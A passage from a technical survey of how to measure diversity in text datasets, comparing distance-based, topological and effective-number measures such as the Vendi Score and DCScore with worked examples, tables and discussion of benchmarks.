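The mean doesn't reveal the copies because the four distances of 3 offset the two distances of 0. It can even be higher for a set with copies. An even spread over A's range, {0, 1, 2, 3}, has a mean of only 1.67, and no four points within that range have a higher mean than A. Mironov and Prokhorenkova point out in *Measuring Diversity* (2024) that both the mean and the largest pairwise distance can reach their maximum on a set full of duplicates. They propose that a reliable measure should fall when a copy replaces a distinct text, rise when any distance grows while the others stay fixed, and change continuously.

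Chamfer distance detects the copies but ignores the distance between the two pairs. A scores 0, the same as four copies of one text, even though the texts at 0 differ from those at 3. The score would still be 0 if the pair at 3 moved to 300. The spanning tree's length is 3 for A, 0 for four copies of one text, and 300 for A with the pair moved.

Removing exact copies first does not fully solve the problem. It turns A into {0, 3}, whose Chamfer distance is 3, well above B's 1.2, because two texts spread over the same range are farther apart than four. Chamfer distance should therefore only be used to compare datasets with the same number of distinct texts. Size affects spanning tree length and cluster inertia differently. They are sums, so they usually grow with the dataset.

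Two other measures in the table would mislead someone looking for redundancy. The radius ranks A above B because the standard deviation gives most weight to texts far from the centre. Cluster inertia ranks A first with one cluster and B first with two, so the ranking depends on how many clusters the user chose in advance.

Mean pairwise distance also levels off as a dataset covers more kinds of text. With *m* groups of equal size, about 1 − 1/*m* of the pairs combine texts from different groups. This share is half for two groups, two thirds for three and three quarters for four, so each new group adds less. In the *emb-diversity* paper, Su and colleagues added sources while keeping the dataset at 1,000 lines. The score was 0.812 for news alone and rose to 0.917 with research abstracts, then 0.941 with GitHub text and 0.952 with YouTube text. Each added source was also more varied internally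 than the one before, so mixing sources does not explain the whole increase.

### Combining several scales

Some newer measures examine a dataset at many distance scales. Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, use *magnitude*, which works as an effective number of distinct points. To compute it, one turns each distance into a similarity *e*^(−*t·d*), inverts the similarity matrix, and adds up all the entries of the result. The factor *t* acts as a zoom. For texts on a line with gaps *g* between neighbours, the calculation simplifies to

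Mag(*t*) = 1 + Σ tanh(*t* · *g*/2)

| Zoom *t* | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 2.61 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Each set looks like a single point from far away, but close up, A has two distinct texts and B has four. Limbeck et al. propose a score called *MagArea*, which is the area under the curve that plots the number of distinct texts against the zoom, up to a zoom at which about 95% of the points count as distinct.

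The group compared 200 randomly scattered points with 200 clustered points spread over a similar area. Average similarity (0.39) and radius (0.59) were the same for both patterns, but MagArea was 133 for the scattered points and 99 for the clustered ones. Adding a text to a dataset also doesn't lower its MagArea. When the researchers added a point at 0.01 to the set {0, 1}, average similarity rose from 0.37 to 0.58, which suggests a loss of diversity, but MagArea rose slightly.

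The matrix has no inverse if the data contain exact copies, so one has to remove them first. This means magnitude doesn't measure balance. A dataset with 99 copies of one text and one copy of another scores the same as a dataset with one copy of each. Magnitude is also slow to compute. Su and colleagues found that, for 10,000 texts, MagArea took 109 times as long as mean pairwise distance, while the spanning tree took 3.5 times as long.

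Topological measures follow how texts join up as a distance threshold rises. At a threshold of zero, every distinct text is a separate component. When the threshold reaches the distance between two components, they merge, and that distance counts as the lifetime of the component that disappears. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, combine the lifetimes ℓ in one score:

PLDiv = ¼ · Σ ℓ²

The lifetimes are the link lengths of the minimum spanning tree, so this version of PLDiv is the tree length with each link squared. Exact copies merge immediately and add nothing. But squaring gives one gap of 3 more weight than three gaps of 1.2, so PLDiv is 2.25 for set A and only 1.08 for set B. Adding a new text halfway between 0 and 3 would lower A's score to 1.13, so a measure that is unaffected by copies can still fall when a new text is added.

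Topology can also record loops, or rings of points around an empty middle, and this is its more distinctive contribution. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on PLDiv, compared it with MagArea on eight pairs of artificial point clouds. The researchers designed one cloud in each pair to have the richer structure, for example by adding a loop or a bridge between groups. PLDiv ranked that cloud higher in all eight pairs and MagArea in seven, which is a small advantage on examples chosen by PLDiv's inventors.

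A test on text gave a larger difference. Ba, Mancenido and Pan took 90 maths problems, each with two correct solutions from different models, and had GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, replace the steps of one solution with paraphrases of the other's. The loop version of PLDiv fell by 60%. The component version and MagArea each fell by about 9%, and Distinct-1 rose slightly because the paraphrases used different words. However, they had represented each pair of solutions as two paths with a shared start and end, which builds a loop into the data. The result therefore supports using the measure to compare solution paths, but it is weaker evidence that loops among ordinary text embeddings are meaningful.

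*Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) proposes a diversity measure for points in Euclidean space and proves that it does not change when points are duplicated, rises with every new distinct point, and meets all three requirements in *Measuring Diversity*.

### Outliers and garbled text

If a metric is guaranteed to rise with every new point, it rises for a string of random characters as well as for a useful text. If a garbled text at 20 replaces the last text in set B, the mean pairwise distance rises from 2 to 10.2, the Chamfer distance from 1.2 to 5.3 and the spanning tree length from 3.6 to 20. PLDiv increases more than seventyfold because it squares the length of the long link.

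Cosine distances cannot exceed 2, which limits the effect of any single text, but a small share of bad texts can still raise diversity scores noticeably. Suppose that recipes in a large dataset are 0.4 apart on average and 0.15 from their nearest neighbour. Replacing 5% of them with garbled strings, each at a distance of 1 from every other text, would raise the mean pairwise distance by about 15% and the Chamfer distance by about 28%. Both scores would improve even though the dataset had become less useful. Such text turns up even in edited sources. One of the "sentences" that Su and colleagues extracted from Wikipedia was a list of ministers followed by a section heading.

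Distances alone cannot separate garbled text from rare but valuable text. In a simulation for *PLDiv*, Ba and colleagues replaced between 20 and 100 points of a 200-point cluster with widely scattered ones. The diversity score rose steadily with the number of points replaced, which they count as a success on imbalanced data. The score should rise if the scattered points represent rare topics, but not if they represent errors. The paper acknowledges that the score does not measure quality.

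A measure called *span* is the 90th percentile of the distances from each text to the centre of the dataset, so the most distant tenth of the texts can move farther out without changing it. Ignoring these extremes gives partial protection against garbled text but also discards information about rare topics. Filtering for quality before measuring diversity avoids that trade-off, provided the filter does not remove unusual texts.

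A small training experiment found no clear benefit from choosing distant texts. Ba, Abolhasani and Pan (2025), in *Predict Training Data Quality via Its Geometry in Metric Space*, ranked the texts in five classification datasets by each text's distance to the text farthest from it. They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on 500 texts taken from the outer half, from the inner half, or at random from the whole range. Average accuracy was 83.2% for the outer texts, 83.6% for the inner texts and 84.5% for the random ones. The standard deviations were 1.3 to 2.1 points, so these differences may be due to chance.

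### What the embedding represents

Every score in this section depends on which differences the embedding model represents. For *emb-diversity*, Su and colleagues compared 826 essays by people with 826 by language models on the same topics. They embedded all the essays with two models, one trained to represent meaning and the other to represent style independently of content.

| Embedding | Human essays, MPD | Model essays, MPD |
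|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Style | 0.348 | 0.089 |

With the meaning embedding, the two collections look equally diverse, as one might expect when their topics match. With the style embedding, the human essays are about four times as far apart from each other as the model-written ones. Someone who used only the meaning embedding would have missed the main difference between the collections. The ratio probably also reflects the number of writers, since a few language models can write hundreds of essays.

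Each embedding model has its own typical range of distances, so scores from different models are not comparable. The drop from 0.825 to 0.348 therefore does not mean that people vary more in what they say than in how they say it. Datasets should be compared using the same model.

Distances can also be measured between vectors that aren't computed from the texts. Su's group measured the diversity of a set of languages using vectors that list each language's grammatical features. The mean pairwise distance was 0.079 for Dutch, Danish, Swedish and German, and 0.375 for Dutch, Hungarian, Basque and Yoruba. A meaning embedding that places translations close together would show little of this difference.

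## The effective number of different texts

A mean pairwise distance of 0.82 is hard to interpret on its own because it does not show how many kinds of text a dataset contains. Ecologists avoid this problem by expressing diversity as a count. The *effective number* of species in a forest is the number of equally common, wholly different species that would make a forest just as diverse.

To compute it, one takes the same entropy as for n-grams, but over the shares *p*ᵢ of the categories and with natural logarithms, and exponentiates it:

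Effective number = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ · ln *p*ᵢ)

For six cake recipes and six bread recipes, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, and the effective number is exactly 2. For ten cake recipes and two bread recipes, the entropy is 0.45 and the effective number is 1.57. For 94 cake recipes and six bread recipes, the effective number falls to 1.25.

Doubling the number of equally common categories doubles the effective number, whereas the mean pairwise distance levels off. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) therefore argues that effective numbers can be compared as ratios and percentages.

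Most text datasets have no agreed categories. If every text were its own category, a dataset of *n* texts would always score *n*, even if all of them were paraphrases of one sentence. The calculation therefore needs a way to count two texts as partly the same.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng's solution replaces the shares of categories with numbers computed from a similarity matrix *K*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the similarity of texts *i* and *j*, and every text has a similarity of 1 to itself. The *Vendi Score* takes three steps:

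1. Divide every entry of *K* by the number of texts, *n*.
2. Find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result.
3. Compute the entropy of the eigenvalues and exponentiate it.

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ · ln λᵢ)

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. With cosine similarity, each eigenvalue of *K*/*n* is the share of the embeddings' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The score is 1 when all the embeddings point the same way, because one direction accounts for all of the squared length. It is *n* when the embeddings are all at right angles to each other, because *n* directions then have equal shares.

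The eigenvalues of *K*/*n* always add up to 1, because its diagonal entries do. If none is negative, they can be treated as the shares of categories. Cosine similarity guarantees that there are no negative eigenvalues, but an arbitrary table of similarity ratings may not.

If four texts form two pairs of exact duplicates, with a similarity of 0 between the pairs, *K*/4 has two 2×2 blocks in which every entry is ¼, and zeros everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the score is 2, the number of different texts.

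For two texts with similarity *s*, the matrix *K*/2 has ½ on the diagonal and *s*/2 elsewhere. It multiplies the vector (1, 1) by (1 + *s*)/2 and the vector (1, −1) by (1 − *s*)/2, so these two factors are its eigenvalues. Suppose an embedding model assigns a similarity of 0.9 to pair P, the paraphrases about the cat and the mouse, and 0.3 to pair Q, the unrelated sentences about the bank.

| Pair | Similarity | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score |
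|---|---|---|---|
| P (same meaning) | 0.9 | 0.95, 0.05 | 1.22 |
| Q (different meanings) | 0.3 | 0.65, 0.35 | 1.91 |

The score now ranks Q above P, unlike all six lexical measures. This improvement comes entirely from the similarities used. When Friedman and Dieng applied the score to image captions, they measured similarity by shared n-grams of one to four words. With that similarity, P would score 2.00 and Q 1.53, so P would rank above Q again. They found that five human captions of an image score 4.88 on average, which therefore means that the captions share few phrases, although all five describe the same picture.

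Friedman and Dieng proved that the score ranges from 1 to *n*, does not depend on the order of the texts, and stays the same if one merges identical texts and adds their weights. Unlike magnitude, it therefore reflects balance. A dataset with 99 copies of one text and one copy of a wholly different text scores 1.06, while a dataset with one copy of each scores 2.

Another property, *partitioning*, applies when a dataset consists of groups with no similarity between them. The overall score then depends only on each group's size and score. If half of a dataset is recipes with a score of 4 and the other half is tenancy agreements with a score of 9, the whole dataset scores 2 · √(4 · 9), or 12.

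The Vendi Score can also differ between datasets with the same average similarity. Suppose two texts have a similarity of 1 if they share both topic and style, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 otherwise. The first dataset below pairs each topic with its own style, and the second uses every combination of topic and style.

| Dataset | Mean pairwise similarity | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 formal recipes, 2 chatty reviews | 0.33 | 2.00 |
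| 1 formal recipe, 1 chatty recipe, 1 formal review, 1 chatty review | 0.33 | 2.83 |

The score also differs between sets A and B from the previous section, which have the same mean distance. If similarity is *e* to the power of minus the distance, A, which has two pairs of duplicates, scores 2.00 and B scores 3.73.

Friedman and Dieng found a real case of this kind among eight molecule generators. A hidden Markov model had the third-highest average dissimilarity, but its Vendi Score was 251 for 2,500 molecules, while the other generators scored between 475 and 537. Its output contained clusters of identical molecules, but the clusters differed so much from one another that the average dissimilarity was still high.

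A high score for synthetic text may come from varied prompts rather than from a generator that gives varied answers. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) splits the entropy into a part that comes from the prompts and a part that the model adds.

### Weighting rare and common kinds

Ecologists use a whole family of effective numbers, known as *Hill numbers*, which differ in how much weight they give to rare species. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) notes that ecologists often call them "true diversity". Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended the Vendi Score in the same way:

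VS_*q* = (Σ λᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1−*q*))

The number *q* is the *order*. At order 0, the score is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. As *q* approaches 1, the score approaches the ordinary Vendi Score, and as *q* grows without limit, it approaches 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The score never increases as *q* increases. Pasarkar and Dieng also proved that when the kinds of text in a dataset are completely dissimilar, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the kinds' shares of the dataset, so the score equals the Hill number and can be computed without labeling the texts.

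The table applies the formula to a lopsided dataset of 100 samples in four wholly dissimilar kinds, and to pair P.

| Order *q* | 85, 5, 5 and 5 samples of four kinds | Pair P (similarity 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.65 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 2.54 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| ∞ | 1.18 | 1.05 |

At a low order, the formula reflects the three rare kinds, but it also counts two paraphrases as nearly two texts. This is because a small eigenvalue can come from either a rare kind or slight differences within a common one, and the formula does not distinguish the two.

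Pasarkar and Dieng observed this trade-off when they removed a rare shape, about 1% of the samples, from a simulation of a small molecule. The scores of order 0.5 and 1 changed markedly, while those of very low and very high order hardly changed. They recommend order 0.5 or 1 for detecting a rare kind when there is variation within the common kinds.

They recommend the score of infinite order for detecting duplicates, which makes sense because a large block of copies produces a large eigenvalue and therefore a low score. Their evidence from 40 image generators is harder to interpret. They found that the generators with the highest scores of infinite order stayed closest to their training images, and concluded that these generators produced large groups of near-duplicates. But by the formula, large groups should lower the score. Many small groups, each around a different training image, would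 fit the result better.

Order 2 has a practical advantage. Jalali, Li and Farnia (2023) proposed it under the name *Rényi kernel entropy*, or RKE, as a way to estimate the number of modes, or clusters, in generated samples:

RKE = −ln[(1/*n*²) · Σ *s*ᵢⱼ²]

Here the sum includes every entry of the similarity matrix, so it requires no eigenvalues. The exponential of RKE is the Vendi Score of order 2. *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* (2024) expresses this score as 1 divided by the mean squared similarity of two randomly drawn samples. For pair P, the squared similarities are 1, 0.81, 0.81 and 1, and their mean of 0.905 gives the score of 1.10 in the table. If similarity is 1 for identical items and 0 for all others, the formula reduces to the ordinary Hill number of order 2, 1/Σ*p*ᵢ².

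### DCScore

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, approach the problem as a classification task. Each of the *n* texts is its own class, and a classifier has to assign every text to a class using only the similarities. If the texts are distinct, it assigns each to its own class with confidence. If they are alike, it spreads its probability over many classes. *DCScore* is the sum of the probabilities of the correct assignments:

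*P*ᵢᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ)

DCScore = Σ *P*ᵢᵢ

The *temperature* τ controls how sharply the classifier separates similar texts. When every text has a similarity of 1 to itself, an equivalent formula is easier to interpret:

DCScore = Σᵢ 1 / Σⱼ exp((*s*ᵢⱼ − 1)/τ)

The inner sum is a soft count of the texts that resemble text *i*, including text *i* itself. A text with no near neighbours adds 1 to the score, and each of ten identical texts adds 0.1.

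Zhu and colleagues prove four properties of the score. It ranges from 1 for identical texts to *n* for completely distinct ones, stays the same when a dataset is merged with an exact copy of itself, does not depend on the order of the texts, and is lower when an added text is more similar to the existing ones. The proof of the upper limit assumes that the classifier classifies each distinct text with certainty. With cosine similarity, this is only approximately true, and only when τ is small.

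| Temperature τ | Pair P (similarity 0.9) | Pair Q (similarity 0.3) | Two wholly dissimilar texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.34 | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At a temperature of 1, two texts with nothing in common score about 1.5. Ten such texts score 2.32, and the score can't exceed *e*, or about 2.72, however many are added. At a temperature of 0.01, the paraphrases count as two texts. A low temperature also stops the score from reflecting how balanced the dataset is, so 99 copies of one text and one copy of a dissimilar text score 2.

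Zhu and colleagues state that they used cosine similarity and a temperature of 1, but those settings cannot produce the scores they report, which are about 10 for batches of ten texts and up to 2,082 for collections of a few thousand. The results they list for the inner product are identical to their main results, so the experiments most likely used inner products of embeddings that had not been scaled to length 1. With unscaled embeddings, the score also depends on the length of each vector. Users who follow the stated settings will get very different scores.

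Zhu's group validated the score mainly against the generation temperature, a separate setting that makes a language model's word choices more random when raised. They had two Llama 2 models from 2023 write film reviews and story endings at 21 temperatures, with and without an example in the prompt. Across the eight combinations of model, task and prompt type, the Spearman correlation with temperature ranged from 0.978 to 0.997 for DCScore, from 0.982 to 0.996 for the Vendi Score, and from 0.970 to 0.994 for Distinct-*n* with 5-grams.

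DCScore beat the Vendi Score in two of the eight combinations, tied in three and lost in three, so these results don't show that DCScore is more accurate. They also don't show that it captures meaning, since a count of repeated phrases did almost as well. A higher temperature changes wording, content and the number of errors at once, so a measure of any of these could do well on this test.

Comparisons with human judgement are more informative but small. Three people compared sets of five texts, and their rankings correlated with DCScore at 0.79 to 0.90. The generation temperature alone predicted the human rankings better, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.98. Where DCScore did worse, the texts often began with the same words, which the judges tended to disregard but which still affected the score. DCScore's correlations with GPT-4's rankings ranged from 0.61 to 0.91.

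### Computing cost

Finding the eigenvalues of an *n* × *n* matrix takes a number of steps proportional to *n*³, so doubling a dataset multiplies the work by eight. The computation is much faster when similarity is the inner product of embeddings with *d* dimensions. Let *X* be the matrix with one embedding per row. The *n* × *n* matrix *XX*ᵀ and the *d* × *d* matrix *X*ᵀ*X* have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the smaller matrix gives the exact result in about *d*²*n* steps. For 50,000 texts and 384 dimensions, this is roughly 17,000 times fewer than *n*³.

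The shortcut does not apply to every similarity function. A common alternative is the Gaussian kernel, where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the embeddings and σ is the bandwidth:

*s*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

DCScore needs less computation in this case because its work grows with *n*², while the Vendi Score's grows with *n*³. On 64,000 sentences from film reviews, Zhu and colleagues measured 117 seconds for DCScore and 449 for the Vendi Score with a Gaussian kernel. With the inner product, DCScore took 112 seconds and the Vendi Score took 76. The gaps were proportionally smaller on Yelp reviews, probably because embedding the texts took most of the time.

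RKE also needs only *n*² similarities for a general kernel, because it involves no eigenvalues. *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) describes the same shortcut. For the other orders, one can approximate the similarity matrix from a subset of its columns (the Nyström method) or compute the score on a random subset of the texts.

### Dependence on sample size

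A sample of 100 texts cannot have an effective number above 100, even if it comes from a source with 1,000 equally common kinds of text. Small samples therefore tend to understate the diversity of their source. How quickly this error disappears as the sample grows depends on the order and the kernel. The table shows the scores when every pair of texts has a similarity of 0.7.

| Number of texts | Vendi Score (order 1) | Vendi Score (order 2) |
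|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8 | 2.00 |
| 500 | 11.8 | 2.04 |
| 5,000 | 23.7 | 2.04 |

The order-1 score keeps growing because each new text adds a small eigenvalue, and the many small eigenvalues together contribute much of the entropy. The order-2 score squares the eigenvalues, which makes the contribution of the small ones negligible.

*Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2024) reports a similar pattern for photographs. With cosine similarity in 768 dimensions, the order-1 score had almost settled by 5,000 samples. With a Gaussian kernel, it was still rising substantially at 20,000, about the largest sample people usually use to compute it. RKE came close to its limit within 10,000 samples for both kernels, and the paper proves that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for any kernel.

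Friedman and Dieng cited a proof of the same rate for the order-1 score, but Ospanov and Farnia object that the bound may not guarantee convergence at practical sample sizes. They propose the *truncated Vendi Score*, which keeps only the *t* largest eigenvalues and adds an equal share of the sum of the others to each. It converges with a number of samples proportional to *t*, but the user has to choose *t*, and the score cannot exceed *t*.

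With cosine similarity, the Vendi Score settles quickly as the dataset grows because the number of embedding dimensions limits it. The similarity matrix of 384-dimensional embeddings has at most 384 nonzero eigenvalues, so the score cannot exceed 384, even for a million unrelated texts. The score then measures how evenly the texts use the available directions and is no longer a literal count of different texts. It is therefore safest to compare random samples of equal size.

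### Dependence on the kernel

A Gaussian kernel has no such ceiling, but its bandwidth largely determines the result. The score approaches *n* when the bandwidth is very small, because any two different texts then have a similarity near 0, and it approaches 1 when the bandwidth is very large, because all similarities then approach 1. Friedman and Dieng warn that a badly chosen similarity function can make every dataset look diverse or every dataset uniform. Pasarkar and Dieng leave open how the choice of kernel interacts with the order *q*.

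With cosine similarity, two texts whose embeddings point in opposite directions have a Vendi Score of 1, the same as two identical texts, even though their similarity is −1. The eigenvalues depend only on the line along which each embedding lies, so reversing an embedding doesn't change them. RKE has the same flaw because it squares the similarities. Strongly negative similarities are uncommon among text embeddings, but they are worth checking for in vectors from another source, such as a model's gradients.

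### Garbled text

Garbled text raises effective numbers, as it does distance scores. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 recipes, each with a similarity of 0.6 to every other. Replacing 50 of them with strings of random characters, which have a similarity of 0 to the recipes and to one another, would raise the dataset's effective number.

| Measure | 1,000 recipes | 950 recipes, 50 garbled strings | Change |
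|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score (order 1) | 31.0 | 37.9 | +22% |
| Vendi Score (order 2) | 2.77 | 3.07 | +11% |
| DCScore, τ = 1 | 1.49 | 1.58 | +6% |
| DCScore, τ = 0.1 | 51.8 | 99.5 | +92% |

At a temperature of 0.1, DCScore nearly doubles because each garbled string counts as almost a whole text, while the 950 recipes together count as about 52. A higher order or temperature reduces the effect of the garbled strings, but also hides rare subjects. In the first column, the effective number for the same recipes ranges from 1.5 to 52, depending on the formula.

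In practice, random strings raise the score much less if the embedding model assigns them all similar vectors, because they then form only one extra cluster. Friedman and Dieng acknowledge that random noise can get a high Vendi Score and recommend always reporting the score alongside a measure of quality.

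## Testing whether a measure responds to diversity

A diversity measure can fail in two ways. Its score may not rise when a dataset becomes more diverse, or it may rise but have no relation to how well a trained model performs. The two failures need separate tests. A score may correlate with a model's test results because it also reflects the quality or length of the texts, so the correlation cannot prove that the score measures diversity.

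Checking whether a score responds to diversity requires sets of texts whose ranking by diversity is already known. Researchers have obtained such sets by changing a generator's settings, asking people to write them, collecting judgements, and sampling from labelled categories.

### Temperature and texts written to order

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) proposed a general procedure for testing a diversity measure. The tester picks a setting that controls some kind of diversity, produces sets of texts at different values of that setting, scores each set with the measure, and computes the Spearman correlation between the setting and the score.

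The first test varied the generation temperature. Two models from 2019 wrote endings for short stories, replied to Reddit comments and continued three-word prompts at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2.

In the second test, crowd workers wrote five answers to the same prompt, making the content of the answers as different as possible. They then chose one of their answers and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one varied set included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a rephrased set consisted of versions of "Not much". A good measure of content diversity should score the varied sets higher than the rephrased ones.

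Other workers rated the diversity of the sets from 1 to 5, so Tevet and Berant could compare automatic scores with human ones. The table shows the correlations for Distinct-n (averaged over n-grams of one to five words), distances between Sentence-BERT embeddings, and the human ratings.

| Test | Task | Distinct-n | Sentence-BERT | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | stories | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
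| Temperature | replies | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Temperature | three-word prompts | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Content | stories | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Content | replies | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Content | three-word prompts | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n predicts the temperature better than people do, but it is the worst of the three at recognising varied content. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the wording of texts and not their meaning. Raising it also introduces errors, and one story about a fire, generated at a temperature of 1.1, ended "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." A high correlation with temperature is therefore weak evidence that a measure captures diversity of meaning. Five years later, Zhu and colleagues still relied mainly on this correlation to validate DCScore.

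The content test has only two levels of diversity, so even a score that separates them perfectly has a Spearman correlation of only about 0.87 if it gives every set a different value. The human ratings of the stories came close to this, at 0.85, and a single cut-off on those ratings sorted 95% of the sets correctly.

Tevet and Berant also released McDiv, a benchmark of 6,000 such sets. They selected half of the sets so that Distinct-n has no correlation with the correct answer, so to do well on these a measure has to respond to something other than repeated phrases. On the replies in this harder half, human ratings correlated with the correct answer at about 0.7 and the best automatic measure at 0.6.

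The content test has a clearer ground truth than the temperature test, but it covers only sets of five short texts with the same prompt. A measure that passes it could still fail on a dataset of 10,000 texts about many subjects. The test also can't show whether a score responds to variety, balance or disparity.

### Judgements by people and models

Human ratings are an imperfect standard for diversity because people don't rate it independently of quality. In a pilot study, Tevet and Berant found that raters gave low diversity scores to varied but badly written sets and struggled with sets of more than ten texts. In the main study, they had raters first judge the quality of one text, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity.

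Language models can judge many more sets, but they have their own biases. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, used GPT-4o to test 12 measures on sets of four sentences. All the sentences in a set had to contain the same few words, such as "walk", "dog" and "park". When the researchers asked a model which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second in 87% of cases, even though they had shuffled the order. So they had GPT-4o rate each set separately, five times, and compared the average ratings.

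On 70 pairs of well-written sets, GPT-4o agreed with individual human annotators 80.6% of the time, so a measure that matched GPT-4o perfectly would still disagree with a typical annotator on about one pair in five. The five annotators agreed only moderately with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

For sets written by GPT-4-turbo, the Vendi Score of order 0.5 with embeddings agreed with GPT-4o on 80.7% of pairs of sets, Chamfer distance on 80.6% and Distinct-n with 4-grams on 64.0%. Self-BLEU with 3-grams agreed on 48.4%, no better than chance. It agreed on 73.5% of pairs when both sets were well written, but on 27.6% when both were absurd or scrambled. The advantage of embeddings depends on the task. On another dataset, in which models explained why a statement made no sense, Self-BLEU and the Vendi Score agreed with GPT-4o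 about equally often (77.3% and 77.4%).

Zhang and colleagues also altered the sets in known ways, so the results do not depend on a judge. The table shows average scores for GPT-4-turbo's sentences, with Self-BLEU subtracted from 100 so that a higher score always means more diversity. A and B are different sentences, and an asterisk marks a paraphrase.

| Set | Self-BLEU, reversed | Chamfer (× 100) | Vendi Score (order 1) |
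|---|---|---|---|
| four original sentences | 79.5 | 20.1 | 2.01 |
| A, A\*, B, B\* | 64.2 | 3.1 | 1.60 |
| A, A\*, A\*\*, B | 63.3 | 9.5 | 1.55 |
| original sentences, words shuffled | 96.8 | 21.3 | 2.04 |

All three scores fall when paraphrases replace original sentences, but Chamfer distance ranks the two sets with paraphrases in the wrong order. Both sets contain two ideas, and the first is more balanced, yet it scores only a third as high as the second. This is because every sentence in the first set has a close neighbour, while B in the second set has none, which raises that set's average.

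Shuffling the words into nonsense raises all three scores, though only slightly for the two that use embeddings.

### Three axioms

One can also test a measure mathematically, without any texts. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova state the three requirements from the section on distances as axioms for datasets of the same size. *Monotonicity* means that the score rises if at least one distance grows and none shrinks. *Uniqueness* means that replacing a sample that has no duplicate with a copy of another sample lowers the score. *Continuity* means that the score doesn't jump as the distances change gradually.

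They checked 14 existing measures, and none satisfied all three axioms.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | yes | no | yes |
| Chamfer distance | no | no | yes |
| Vendi Score | no | no | yes |
| Determinant of the similarity matrix | no | no | yes |
| RKE | yes | no | yes |
| Share of distinct samples | no | yes | no |

RKE satisfies monotonicity only if no similarity is negative, because its formula squares them.

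*Geometric Kernel Diversity* gives a small example in which three measures violate uniqueness, which requires diversity to rise when a distinct text replaces a copy. Four texts lie on a line at 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, forming two pairs of copies. Moving the last text to 0.25 makes it distinct, but mean pairwise distance falls from 0.33 to 0.29, and the Vendi Score and RKE also fall.

Some violations are too small to matter much in practice. In another example from the same paper, two of the distances between three texts stay at 1 while the third grows from 1.76 to 1.99. With the Gaussian kernel used there, the Vendi Score should rise but falls from 2.294 to 2.288.

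Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three axioms, but computing them is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for large datasets. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* avoids this problem for points in Euclidean space. It places an identical hill with a volume of 1 over each point and measures the total volume that the hills cover, counting overlaps once. Copies add nothing because their hills coincide, while distant points each add almost 1. For points on a line with gaps *g* between neighbours, the score is

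GKD = 1 + Σ *g* / √(*g*² + 4σ²)

where σ sets the width of the hills. With σ = 1, set A from the section on distances, {0, 0, 3, 3}, scores 1.83 and set B, {0, 1.2, 2.4, 3.6}, scores 2.54. In higher dimensions, random sampling can approximate the score in a time proportional to the number of points. The proof covers the exact score, however, and the paper's tests use points and image embeddings, not text.

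The axioms also conflict with balance, one of Stirling's three components. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that if a measure satisfies uniqueness and continuity, its score can't depend on which samples have copies. Like magnitude, such a measure ignores any imbalance that consists of exact copies. Someone who wants a dataset to cover its subjects evenly has good reason to prefer a measure that violates the axioms.

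### EmbDivBench

Su and colleagues built a benchmark, EmbDivBench, that tests whether embedding-based measures respond to variety, balance and disparity separately. It covers 21 measures in four families:

- *Distance-based* measures, such as mean pairwise distance and Chamfer distance, summarise the pairwise distances directly.
- *Geometry-based* measures, such as cluster inertia and the log-determinant, describe the shape or volume of the set of embeddings.
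- *Distribution-based* measures, such as the Vendi Score, RKE and DCScore, describe how the data are distributed, often through an entropy.
- *Graph-based* measures treat the samples as a network. The two in the benchmark are the length of the minimum spanning tree and Graph Entropy.

For each component, the researchers built a sequence of five datasets, each with 10,000 samples. They varied that component across the sequence and kept the other two as constant as possible.

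| Component | What changes over the five levels | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 topics | equal shares, 10 broader domains |
| Balance | from equal shares to half of all samples in one topic | 50 topics, 10 domains |
| Disparity | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 domains | 50 topics, equal shares |

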